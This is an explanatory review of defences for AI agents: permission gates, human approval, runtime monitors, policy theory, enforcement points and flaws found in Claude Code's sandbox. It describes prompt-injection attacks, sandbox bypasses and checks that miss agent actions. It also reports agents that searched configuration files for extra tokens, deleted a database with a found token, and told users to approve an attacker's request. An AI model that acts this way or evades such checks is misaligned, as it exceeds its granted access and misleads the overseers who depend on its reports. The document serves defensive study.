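The test of the instruction covered only access requests and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In another version of the pages, the addresses and code labelled the untrusted parts, and only 1 attack in 10 got past the same instruction. An attacker's page would not have these labels, so tests that include them can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

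The gate did not make the model harder to manipulate. In all 70 runs, the agent sent the forbidden request, often more than once, and the service refused all 103 requests. In another test, the page named a different account from the one in the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested access to the page's account in all five runs, and the gate refused each time. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all eight runs and sent no request.

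The gate applies least privilege to a single task. A valid session no longer lets the agent approve whatever a page suggests, so an attacker can cause only an approval the user has already requested. Each set-up had at most ten runs, and the attack was less reliable with other models and wordings. For example, a less direct note succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 10 runs on the labelled pages.

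Producing the list is the harder problem. Hossen either wrote it by hand or used a simple program that recognised two fixed forms of request. A program that interprets ordinary requests would make mistakes, each of which would either block something the user wanted or allow something they did not. The service also needs a way to identify when an agent is using the session.

### What narrow permissions cost

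Researchers have measured how much excess access agents have more often than how much work is lost by removing it. All 73 authorised actions went through Hossen's gate, but the instructions for those tasks specified exactly what to approve. The gate would refuse a vague request such as "complete any pending setup tasks" even if the address on the page were legitimate. The user would have to repeat the request with the address in it, and nobody knows how often that would happen in normal use. SC Media says that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too restricted to be useful, but gives no figures.

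Restricting permissions is difficult partly because an agent's needs change. After summarising issues, a coding assistant might have to repair a failed build, which requires permission to change code. An operator can grant every permission in advance, which leaves the agent with too much access most of the time, or issue a new token for each task.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a middle course in which the agent starts with little access and borrows more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan uses up part of a budget that refills gradually. More powerful permissions cost more, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The price also rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as all three properties in the Rule of Two:

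price multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination present)

The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three properties is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever budget remains. A property counts for the rest of the session even if the agent gives up the access, because private text it has read is still in the model's context. Parkinson and colleagues present this as a research proposal and have not yet shown how well it works or how many tasks it would interrupt.

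### Human approval

A person can also grant permission one action at a time. This is more flexible than fixed access because the person can judge whether a particular use fits the task, but it works only if they examine each request.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

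These rates alone do not show that people are inattentive, since most requests are probably harmless. If 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only those accepts 99%, and one who refuses nothing accepts 100%. To measure attention, researchers need to know what share of the dangerous requests people refuse.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a practice environment. Partway through, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with fatigue, although testers who reached that many prompts may have differed in other ways.

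The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Their own files were not at risk, so they might be more careful when working with those. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting a mode in which a model approves actions instead of the user. Even so, 13.6% is so low that user approval looks like a weak defence for long coding sessions.

People did better in the everyday tasks that Yan studied, where those who reviewed every action blocked more than half of the overreach. They saw relatively few prompts, each in plain language, and many of the actions were overreach. Their answers also depended on the consequences. Of 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 7 approved a public post about the user's travels. This caution interfered little with the tasks, as the group completed 94.1% of the required actions.

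People may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Users must reject some plans because of their quality rather than their safety, so the comparison does not prove that people would catch more attacks by reviewing plans.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems, along with five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users change or withdraw permissions they had granted, but few of the research systems did. Parkinson and colleagues add that permission prompts rarely take account of what the agent can already do or how often it has asked. A request to post online deserves more scrutiny once the agent has read a secret, and the prompt could mention that the agent has read one.

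The explanation in a prompt should not come from the agent. In Hossen's experiment, the gate stopped the agent from approving the attacker's access request, but in 49 of 53 runs the agent's final report advised the user to approve it. The approval must also apply to the exact action that will run. Hossen cites cases in which people approved a summary that did not match the action. A better prompt may not make people feel any safer, since Yan's participants reported similar control under all three designs, even though the amount of overreach they blocked differed considerably.

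### Protection against the five kinds of failure

Restricting permissions is most valuable against prompt injection. The model can still follow an attacker's instructions, but it cannot leak a secret it cannot reach. However, the attacker can misuse any permission the task requires, unless the service limits that permission to the particular action the user requested.

Restricting permissions protects against error and overreach in the same way, provided the operator considers every credential the agent can reach. Giving an agent a narrow token achieves little if it can read a file containing a broader one. In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also used a token it had found while working.

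A code defect in the harness does less damage when the agent has few permissions, because the services the agent contacts still refuse requests that those permissions don't cover. This protection fails if the defect is in the service that checks permissions, or if the defect exposes a more powerful credential on the same machine.

Restricting an agent's permissions corrects one unsafe setting, excess access, and makes other unsafe settings less serious. For example, if the maintainer switches off approval prompts on a machine with no release keys, the agent may still damage files there, but it cannot publish a release.

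A malicious component usually runs with the same access as the program that loads it. Running the agent under a separate account with few credentials limits what the component can steal, but the component can still take or misuse anything that account can reach.

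## What can a perfectly built runtime check enforce?

A runtime check, unlike a credential, can take into account what the agent did earlier. For example, it can block replies once the agent has read a secret. But even a check that has no bugs and sees every action can enforce only some kinds of rules.

### The reference monitor

The idea of checking every action goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main threat in the study was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program. An AI agent that follows a stranger's instructions poses much the same problem, since it already has access and can write and run its own programs.

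The study proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user behind the attempt may do. The mechanism that does this has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it every time.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If a program can alter the monitor, the monitor's decisions can't be trusted. If some programs can skip the monitor, they become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. If the monitor is too large to analyse, nobody can know that it works.

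Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this protection was off whenever the operating system acted on a user's behalf. The whole operating system, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too large to verify as the monitor. A check built into a large agent harness has the same problem.

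Anderson also doubted that teams of friendly attackers could prove a system secure, because fixing the flaws they find does not show that none remain. Anthropic's repeated fixes to Claude Code Action are an example.

### Rules whose violations show

A monitor that meets all three requirements still knows only what has happened so far. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the consequences for a monitor that watches a program and stops it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation shows at some finite point. After that point, nothing the program does can repair the violation. More exactly, a rule is a safety property if this holds for every sequence of actions that breaks it:

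there is a step i such that the first i actions, followed by any continuation at all, still break the rule

| Rule | Safety property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens a file without permission | Yes | The forbidden attempt is the violation |
| The program sends no message after reading a file | Yes | The first such message is the violation |
| Every customer who pays eventually receives the service | No | The service could still come later |
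| The program's messages reveal nothing about a secret | No | One run alone cannot show whether they do |

The maintainer's rule that the agent must not post after reading a secret has the same form as the rule about messages. The monitor has to remember only whether the agent has read a secret, but it also has to recognise every way of posting.

A monitor can prevent actions but cannot make anything happen. It can stop the agent from using a leaked key, for example, but cannot ensure that the maintainer eventually replaces it. Adding a deadline does not always help. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*.

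A monitor can't enforce the last rule in the table, for a different reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor sees only what the program did send. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing no messages after the program reads the secret. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages. In the extreme case, a monitor could block everything and so satisfy any safety property that allows inaction.

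### A spending cap, a revocation and a payment

Schneider's monitor stops the whole program, whereas a check on an AI agent usually refuses one action and lets the agent continue. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, examines which rules such a check can enforce when actions are irreversible. The example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
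- It never transfers more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day.
- After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing more.

To enforce the spending cap, the check keeps a total for each recipient and day. It allows a transfer only if:

amount already sent + new amount ≤ cap

If the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent someone $450, the check allows another $50 but blocks $51. The check needs a trustworthy clock, because a false date would start a new total. Revocation is simpler because the check only has to record whether it has happened.

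Ray requires the check to let no violation through, and also never to block or change an action in a sequence that obeys the rule throughout. A check can meet both requirements for a rule P exactly when:

P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

Good(P) is the set of finite action sequences that have not broken the rule. RA[T; Π] is the collection of sets of sequences that a simple machine can recognise using a fixed number of internal states, a few slots for storing data, and counters. T is the set of comparisons the machine can make, such as whether a total exceeds a cap. Π is a list of yes-or-no facts that the machine receives from outside, which the theorem assumes are correct. In plain terms, every violation must show after a finite number of actions, and the check must have enough memory and information to recognise it at that point.

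Ray proves that such rules are enforceable by running the machine alongside the agent and refusing any action that would take the sequence out of Good(P). The proof that other rules are not enforceable uses the fact that the check must act before it knows how the sequence will end.

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" is difficult to enforce because no confirmation has arrived when the assistant proposes a payment. Blocking the payment may interfere with an assistant that was about to obtain confirmation, but if the check allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the check cannot recall the money.

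A system that could hold a payment until it was confirmed could enforce this rule, but Ray's check has to act on each payment immediately. An operator can also replace the rule with a safety property, such as "no payment before its confirmation" or "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". The second limits the loss to one payment.

An enforceable rule may still be useless because it never applies to anything, and software cannot always detect this. If a policy language has two counters that can go up or down and trigger a rule at zero, no program can determine for every policy whether it would ever block an action. Ray proves that a program can always determine this in a more limited language, where counters only go up and rules compare them with fixed limits. The limited language can express spending caps and revocations.

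### Rules that depend on meaning

The rule about personal data is harder to enforce, because a check cannot recognise personal data by counting or comparing. It needs a judge, usually another language model, to score each email. The judge may miss a violation or block an email that follows the rule. The theorem about enforceable rules assumes a judge that never makes a mistake, but none of the 23 judges that Ray tested perfectly separated harmful instructions from harmless ones.

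An operator can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose a judge rates emails as follows:

| Judge's rating | Emails with personal data | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 80% | 5% |
| Medium risk | 15% | 25% |
| Low risk | 5% | 70% |

A check that blocks only high-risk emails misses 20% of the violations and blocks 5% of the harmless emails. If it also blocks medium-risk emails, it misses 5% of the violations but blocks 30% of the harmless emails. It would have to block every email to catch every violation.

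Ray uses a classic result from statistics to show that this trade-off has a hard limit:

lowest possible false-block rate at miss rate β = roc(β)

A perfectly built check's ROC curve depends only on the information available when the check acts. No other threshold, combination of judges or extra layer of software can improve on that curve with the same information. More information, such as whether an instruction came from the user or a web page, can help.

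An operator can also choose the threshold by testing the judge on known violations. To keep the chance of any violation below 5% in a task with ten steps, the judge should miss at most 0.5% of violations at each step. Meeting this target may mean blocking everything. The guarantee also assumes that real violations resemble the tested ones, and an attacker can add text that misleads the judge. In that case:

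chance of a violation ≤ target + number of steps × increase in the miss rate

If the attacker's text raises the miss rate by 3 percentage points, the 5% guarantee weakens to 35%. The operator could restore the 5% guarantee with a stricter threshold only if they knew the increase was below 0.5 points.

Tests on recorded actions also do not show how an agent reacts to a refusal. Ray describes two systems that behave identically until a check blocks something. One then does nothing further, while the other may attempt a new violation that the check also has to stop.

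Missing information also makes it hard to enforce rules that need no judge. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives the example of an agent helping a woman renew her passport. The agent checks her draft and records that it is ready, but she then edits a required field. A check that receives only the "ready" message cannot distinguish the edited draft from the original.

Alglave and Cousot prove that a check can accept all acceptable cases and no others only if it can distinguish every acceptable case from every unacceptable one. Otherwise, a safe check has to refuse whenever its observations could fit an unacceptable case. In this example, it would have to refuse both drafts. If it could also read when Oma last edited the draft, it could accept the original.

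### Comparing an agent with one that ignores hidden instructions

The strictest definition of keeping a secret is noninterference, which requires that two runs differing only in their secrets look the same to an outsider. Dongol argues that this is too strict for useful agents. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free, which noninterference would forbid. The operator could instead list what the assistant may reveal, but would need a separate list for each task.

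Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent, an imaginary copy that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent has relative security if this holds for every pair of possible secrets:

if an attack on the real agent can reveal which of the two is the true one, some input to the reference agent can reveal it too

Suppose an attacker's email tells the calendar assistant to send the user's calendar, and the assistant obeys. Under relative security, this is not a leak, even though the user never authorised it, because the reference agent would have sent the same calendar in response to an ordinary meeting request. If the email also asks for a password reset code and the assistant sends it, that is a leak, because the reference agent would never send the code.

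The definition can be too lenient. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether a guess at a PIN is correct. For any two PINs, some guess would distinguish them, so a real agent that reveals the whole PIN at once still counts as relatively secure. Dongol also defines a stricter version that excludes the real agent.

### Placing a fence before or after the email

In Dongol's main example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, although this task does not require it. An attacker wrote the email and included an instruction to request a web page whose address contains the account number. If the model obeys, the attacker's server receives the number. This is a leak because the reference agent fetches nothing.

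The monitor can prevent it with a fence, which withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted content:

tools after the read = tools before the read − tools an injected instruction could call

The model may still try to fetch the page, but the monitor refuses, and Alice still gets her summary.

Dongol also examines agents that can send messages and whose plan says when to put up the fence:

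| Order of events | What the attacker can obtain |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, put up the fence | The secret, which the model can send before the fence is up |
| Read the email, put up the fence, read a secret | Anything private that was already in the agent's memory |
| Put up the fence, then read the email | Nothing through an injected message |

An agent can obey instructions in an email at any time after reading it, so the runtime check must be in place by the time the email arrives. Starting the check just before the agent reads a secret is too late.

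The fence theorem generalises the result to every plan and every wording of the attack. It makes four assumptions about the attack and the fence:

- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call.
- The fence covers every tool that such an instruction could call.
- Nothing gives the withdrawn tools back.
- The model does not choose when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's responses.

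Under these conditions, the agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of its messages but not their timing. It also meets the stricter version of the definition. In the proof, the monitor silently refuses each injected call while the reference agent waits. Both agents otherwise take the same steps, so the attacker sees the same messages from both. Claude Code helped write the proofs, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them.

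A real system also has to satisfy seven conditions for the theorem to apply:

- Trusted software runs the plan, so the model cannot skip or change steps.
- The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which handles one request at a time.
- Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- Refusals have no effect that the attacker can see.
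- The attacker cannot see the monitor's internal state or the agent's internal steps.
- Starting a new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted content.
- The attacker cannot write to the sources that the agent trusts.

Ordinary features can violate these conditions. For instance, a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is not a trusted source, and an agent whose memory lasts across sessions may keep an attacker's instructions.

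A fence can also block legitimate work. An agent that has to reply to the email cannot do so if the fence has withdrawn its sending tool. Relative security does not detect this loss because the reference agent loses the tool too, so even a monitor that refuses everything passes the test.

Alice could instead approve the exact text of the reply. Then no other message can go out, although the timing of the reply could still reveal something. If she approves only the use of the sending tool, an injected message can use up her approval before her own reply goes out.

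The theorem does not apply to many coding agents because it requires a plan fixed before the first untrusted read. In Codex CLI, the model chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the last one. A fence would still block the withdrawn tools, but a reference agent would have no fixed plan to follow. The theorem also covers only leaks, so it does not rule out attacks that make an agent do damage without revealing anything.

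### CaMeL's separate planner

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the plan in advance. It develops Willison's idea of using two models, so that the one that plans never sees untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that specifies which tools to call and what data to pass between them.
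2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a separate quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tags and allows or denies the call.

Hidden instructions cannot add a step to the plan, but they can corrupt the values that the quarantined model extracts. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an agent takes a recipient's address from an email and sends a message to it. An injected instruction cannot change the message's subject or body, but the address comes from untrusted text, and its tag records this. The policy must therefore specify whether the agent may send messages to such an address.

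Dongol analyses small agents of this type and finds that the tags are essential. Without them, the quarantined model could copy a user's private notes into an answer that the program then sends. If the monitor blocks everything tagged as private, the agent is relatively secure, but in this example the monitor also blocks the honest reply.

Tags that follow only the data can also miss a leak. If the program sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, neither number is private, but the choice between them can reveal something about the notes. CaMeL's strict mode also tags values with the conditions that led to them, which should prevent this.

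*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that some tasks cannot be planned without reading untrusted text. The agent in the running example faces this problem when it tries the steps in a bug report, because the planning model cannot know the steps without reading the report. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will interfere less with useful work as models get better at planning and coding, but better planning would not solve this problem.

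### What a proof leaves to trust

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language with a core program that checks an agent's tool calls. The core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. In the paper's main example, an agent has to send Alice the public part of a private report. The policy requires the text to come from a function that removes private fields and the address to come from a designated directory, and it allows only one attempt. The core blocks any call that breaks these rules, including a second attempt after the first one fails.

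The core cannot enforce **a missing rule**. If the policy requires only that the text be marked public, the agent can send Alice unrelated public text. Requiring the text to come from the function prevents this, but the agent can still run an attacker's text through the function and send the result. The core applies the policy correctly in both cases. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues closed the second gap by adding a rule on what goes into the function, which they could do only because they had anticipated the problem.

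**A wrong trusted record** also defeats the check. If an attacker takes over the directory and changes Alice's address, the core approves sending the report to the attacker. The core can check that the address came from the directory, but not that it belongs to Alice.

**A compromised monitor** offers no protection, so the application has to protect the core and the path from its decisions to the tools. Agenra does not isolate itself from other Python code running in the same process. The proofs also do not cover the Python code that translates policies and makes the approved calls. Operators have to trust this code, the function that removes private fields, and the people who approve requests.

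Operators can also introduce mistakes when they change a policy. For example, broadening a permission can block legitimate work as well as allow something forbidden. Suppose an agent may delete items A and B once each. The first permission covers B, the second covers A, and the monitor uses the first available permission that fits. An operator then extends the first permission to cover both items. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the extended permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

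Agenra can check whether a change preserves existing workflows. Of 51 test changes the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that did not. But a certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's limit from one email to two preserves every workflow but permits a second email that the original task ruled out.

### Which failures are enforceable in principle?

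A runtime check can stop a harmful action whatever caused it, so it can help with all five kinds of failure. How much it helps depends on whether a rule can describe the harm and whether the action reaches the check.

A runtime check can often prevent harm from a code defect in the harness. If a defect makes the harness ignore the maintainer's ban on network commands, a separate check can still refuse connections to unapproved addresses. The same rule limits the connections a malicious component can make. This protection fails if the defect or the component affects the check itself.

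A check can compensate for unsafe harness settings because it still blocks forbidden actions after a user turns off approval prompts. But its own policy can also be unsafe, and a proof that the check follows the policy will not reveal this.

A runtime check can stop an agent manipulated by prompt injection from sending out a secret. But if the agent has to post replies to strangers, an attacker may still make it post a false one unless the maintainer approves the exact text of each reply.

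A perfectly built check can prevent error and overreach only where the maintainer's wishes can be written as rules about actions. For example, a ban on posting after reading a secret would stop an agent from publishing the full release log in an attempt to help. But a rule to post only the parts of the log that the maintainer would want to share depends on the maintainer's intentions, so the check would have to rely on a judge, which would sometimes make mistakes.

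## Which actions do runtime checks see, and can the checks be broken?

The theorems about runtime checks assume that every relevant action reaches the check and that nobody can tamper with the check. But agents can act by routes that a given check does not cover, and researchers have found serious flaws in the checks.

### Where checks sit and what they can read

Suppose the agent in the running example obeys a hidden instruction and runs a script that reads the release key and sends it to an attacker's server. A check's enforcement point determines how much of this it can observe.

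| Enforcement point | Example | What the check can read | What it would observe here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of the tool servers | agentgateway | The name and inputs of each tool call that passes through it | Nothing, because the script calls no tool server |
| The harness | Claude Code's permission rules | The tool's name, its inputs and the session so far | The command that starts the script |
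| Policy engine in the agent's process | Progent | The inputs to a tool and, in some engines, its name | The command that starts the script |
| Operating-system kernel | ActPlane | File paths, network addresses and which program started which | The script opening the key file and connecting to an address |
| Network filter | The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox | The name of the server that a program contacts | A connection to the attacker's server |

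A gateway relays requests between the harness and the servers that provide its tools. The open-source agentgateway works this way, and so can Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Developers can also load the toolkit into the agent's own program, and Microsoft (2026) offers adapters for LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and other frameworks. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the toolkit evaluates each call separately. If an agent is allowed to read a database and post to Slack, the toolkit would let it copy a customer list to a public channel. The toolkit's log records what the agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.

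The kernel is the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through it to open a file, start another program or use the network, so a check there can also cover scripts and anything they start. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool of the same name that attaches its rules to these requests. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs safely inside the kernel.

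A network filter checks each destination against a list of approved ones. Anthropic's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, so it cannot examine what a program sends. The proxy in Docker's sandboxes has the same limit, and Docker recommends using it only in addition to a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

A filter that approves a site also approves everything the site can do, so files could leak through Anthropic's own approved service. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company fixed this in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, by adding a second proxy. This proxy reads requests to that service and accepts only those with the virtual machine's own session token. Anthropic placed it inside the virtual machine because the company's servers could not tell a Cowork request from any other customer's.

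A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's actions. In Claude Code, the built-in file and web tools, local tool servers and hooks all run outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises users who want one boundary around everything to run the whole harness in a container or virtual machine.

Some checks depend on the agent's cooperation. Kaptein and colleagues call a check voluntary if the agent itself consults the policy engine, because the agent can skip that step. An enforced check is placed so that no action can take effect without passing through it.

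### Fifteen paths and eight designs

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, examined how much of an agent's activity each design covers. They identified 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, and eight designs:

- no check
- a gateway for tool servers that the harness reaches over HTTP, the web's standard protocol
- the same gateway, with all other network traffic blocked
- a gateway for local tool servers too, with all other network traffic blocked
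- the harness's own permission rules
- the harness's rules together with an HTTP gateway
- a policy engine in the agent's process
- a check in the kernel

The table shows which paths each main type of design covers. "Depends" means that the result varies with how the operator connects the parts.

| Path | HTTP gateway | Gateway for all tool servers, other traffic blocked | Harness rules or in-process engine | Kernel |
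|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that changes only the harness's memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation directly from harness code | No | No | No | Yes |
| Program that finishes within the tool call | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Request through a helper program on the same machine | No | No | No | Yes |
| HTTP call to a tool server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
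| Call to a local tool server through standard input and output | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a local tool server through another channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Task passed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Job left with a scheduler | No | No | No | Depends |
| Program that keeps running after the tool call | No | No | No | Yes |
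| Action taken from the model's text without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request to a tool server that is not a tool call | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |

A plain gateway always covers one path, the harness and in-process designs cover five, and a kernel check could cover 13. Only a kernel check can cover direct operations, local helpers, scheduled jobs, lingering programs and requests from tool servers. Even a kernel check can miss a scheduled job, because the job runs later and outside the harness's own programs.

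Some of these entries are open to dispute. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file tools as an example of direct operations that harness rules miss, but according to Anthropic's documentation, permission rules do apply to those tools. They also conclude that combining designs outside the kernel adds information but not coverage. This is true of the five paths that all those designs miss, but the table shows that a network block stops direct connections that harness rules do not cover, so an operator who uses both is better protected than one who uses either alone.

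### Comparing a check's log with the kernel's

A check's log cannot list actions that never reached the check, so it may look complete when it is not. Toyoda and colleagues therefore compared the logs with an independent record of what happened. They ran a set of 15 actions on each design, using a real harness called Pi. These actions cover only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls through standard input and output, direct operations by harness code, and direct network connections. A program fed the harness the same prepared actions every time, so no language model took part.

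Before each run, the program attempted an action that the policy prohibited. It continued only if the check refused the action and logged the refusal, because a check that had not finished starting up would otherwise seem to have missed actions. Tracee, a separate sensor, recorded activity in the kernel throughout. The researchers then compared the two records and classified each action:

- **Checked:** the check recorded a decision to allow or refuse it.
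- **Prevented:** something outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped it.
- **Bypassed:** it took effect without a check or a block.

They confirmed a refusal only if the kernel record showed no trace of the action.

The plain gateway recorded decisions only about HTTP tool calls. Blocking other traffic stopped the two direct network connections, and routing local tool servers through the gateway made it record decisions about their calls too. The harness's rules and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, including writing files, reading credentials and starting programs directly from harness code, took effect without any check. The researchers tested a second harness, OpenClaw, only with the plain gateway, and its counts matched Pi's with that gateway.

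ActPlane, the kernel tool, also checked seven of the 15 actions and missed eight, but they were almost the opposite ones. It missed all seven tool calls because none of its monitoring points covered them, and it missed a network message sent over UDP, which its documentation lists as a gap. It allowed six of the actions it checked and stopped the other by ending a program as it started. A kernel tool can therefore cover a wide range of actions, but only where its developers have added monitoring points. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three Linux kernel versions the researchers tried.

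If ActPlane and the harness checks worked together as they do separately, they would check 14 of the 15 actions. They would miss only the UDP message, which a network block would stop. Toyoda and colleagues did not test this combination.

The study's workload covered only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11, including every "depends" in the table, come from analysis. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussions with two AI models, and it may be incomplete. An action counts as checked even if a badly written policy allows it to do harm, and one successful refusal by ActPlane is little evidence of how reliably it would stop an attacker.

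Still, the study suggests that many organisations have narrow protection. Toyoda and colleagues classified existing products, mostly from documentation, and found that gateways were the largest group and ActPlane was the only kernel-level policy tool.

### Why wider coverage tells a check less

A kernel check can cover scripts because it applies to files and connections, whichever program uses them. But a harmless action and a harmful one can look identical to the kernel. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent writing a file, where the kernel's record does not show whether the file is the data analysis the user asked for or malicious code from a hidden instruction. A monitor in the harness can read the user's request, but after the agent starts a script, it may detect only that the script ran successfully.

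AgentSight tries to combine the two views. It reads the decrypted messages between the harness and the model, records kernel events, and links the messages to the events by timing, by matching file names or commands, and by which program started which. A second language model then judges whether the actions fit the task. In one test, a project's README led the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent an outside server a system file that lists user accounts. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. However, AgentSight doesn't block actions, and the second model can make mistakes.

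ActPlane instead uses a language model to translate a project's instructions into rules for the kernel. To find out how many instructions this could work for, Zheng and colleagues studied 1,361 of them from the instruction files of 64 popular projects. About 45% concerned events that a kernel check can observe, such as running a command or doing two things in a certain order. Checking another 38% required reading the contents of files, and the remaining 17% concerned matters such as how the agent explains itself.

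Even when software could observe a violation, the rule usually left out information the check would need. Of the rules that were not purely about reasoning or style, 73.6% depended on knowledge of the project or the current task. For example, a check cannot enforce "run the tests before committing" until someone specifies which command runs the tests.

ActPlane can also track where data came from. When a program reads a file of secrets, ActPlane attaches a label to the program, and the label spreads to files it writes and programs it starts. A rule can then block network connections from any program with that label. This would stop the script in the running example, but it would also stop a script that legitimately needed to use the key online.

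Access to indirect actions made a large difference in a test by ActPlane's developers. They prepared 114 recorded sessions in which an agent broke a rule directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, and three checks on tool calls detected 34% to 40%. All four did similarly well on direct violations, but the tool-call checks caught almost none of those hidden in files. The developers designed the test to include indirect actions, so the percentages don't show how often the checks would fail in ordinary use.

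A kernel check can also miss changes made on another computer. In a separate test, some unsafe actions got past ActPlane because the agent made the change inside a service, for instance by altering a database. The kernel on the agent's machine handles the connection to the service but not the change itself, so the service would have to refuse it through permission restriction.

### Flaws in Claude Code's sandbox

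Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts* with the claim that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". This is true only while the sandbox works. Researchers have since found several ways around it:

| Flaw | Kind of error | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66479 | The sandbox treated a setting that blocked all outgoing traffic as permission for all of it | An update on 26 November 2025 |
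| CVE-2026-39861 | An unsandboxed part of the harness followed a file link that a sandboxed command had created | Version 2.1.64 |
| Hostname flaw, no CVE number | The network filter and the operating system read the same server name differently | Version 2.1.88, according to Anthropic |
| CVE-2026-55607 | The harness confused which folders held a project's version-control data | Version 2.1.163 |

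GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) gives the link flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. Together, the sandboxed command and the harness could write outside the project folder without permission, though neither could do so alone. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) rates the folder confusion 8.8 and says it could let an attacker run code outside the sandbox. Exploiting either flaw reliably required prompt injection, which the sandbox was meant to contain.

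The hostname flaw could have let an attacker send data to a server the user had not approved. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the researcher Aonan Guan reported it on 3 April 2026 and complained that Anthropic had not assigned the flaw a CVE number or mentioned it in the release notes. Anthropic replied that it had already found the flaw, published the fix on 27 March and shipped it on 31 March. Guan says the flaw lasted until version 2.1.90 in April. On either account, the flaw existed for more than five months after the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025.

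Three of the four flaws arose because two pieces of software interpreted the same name differently. One accepted the name of a file, folder or server, but the other then used that name to reach something different. The symbolic link that got around Claude Code's file rules was another example of this familiar type of error. Developers can reduce the risk by having the same component interpret the name and carry out the action.

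Anthropic found that the standard isolation tools in its own products held up well, while the filtering proxy it wrote itself failed. Other organisations have tested the standard tools against attackers for years. A new check may therefore be weaker than the older software around it, even if its design suits agents better.

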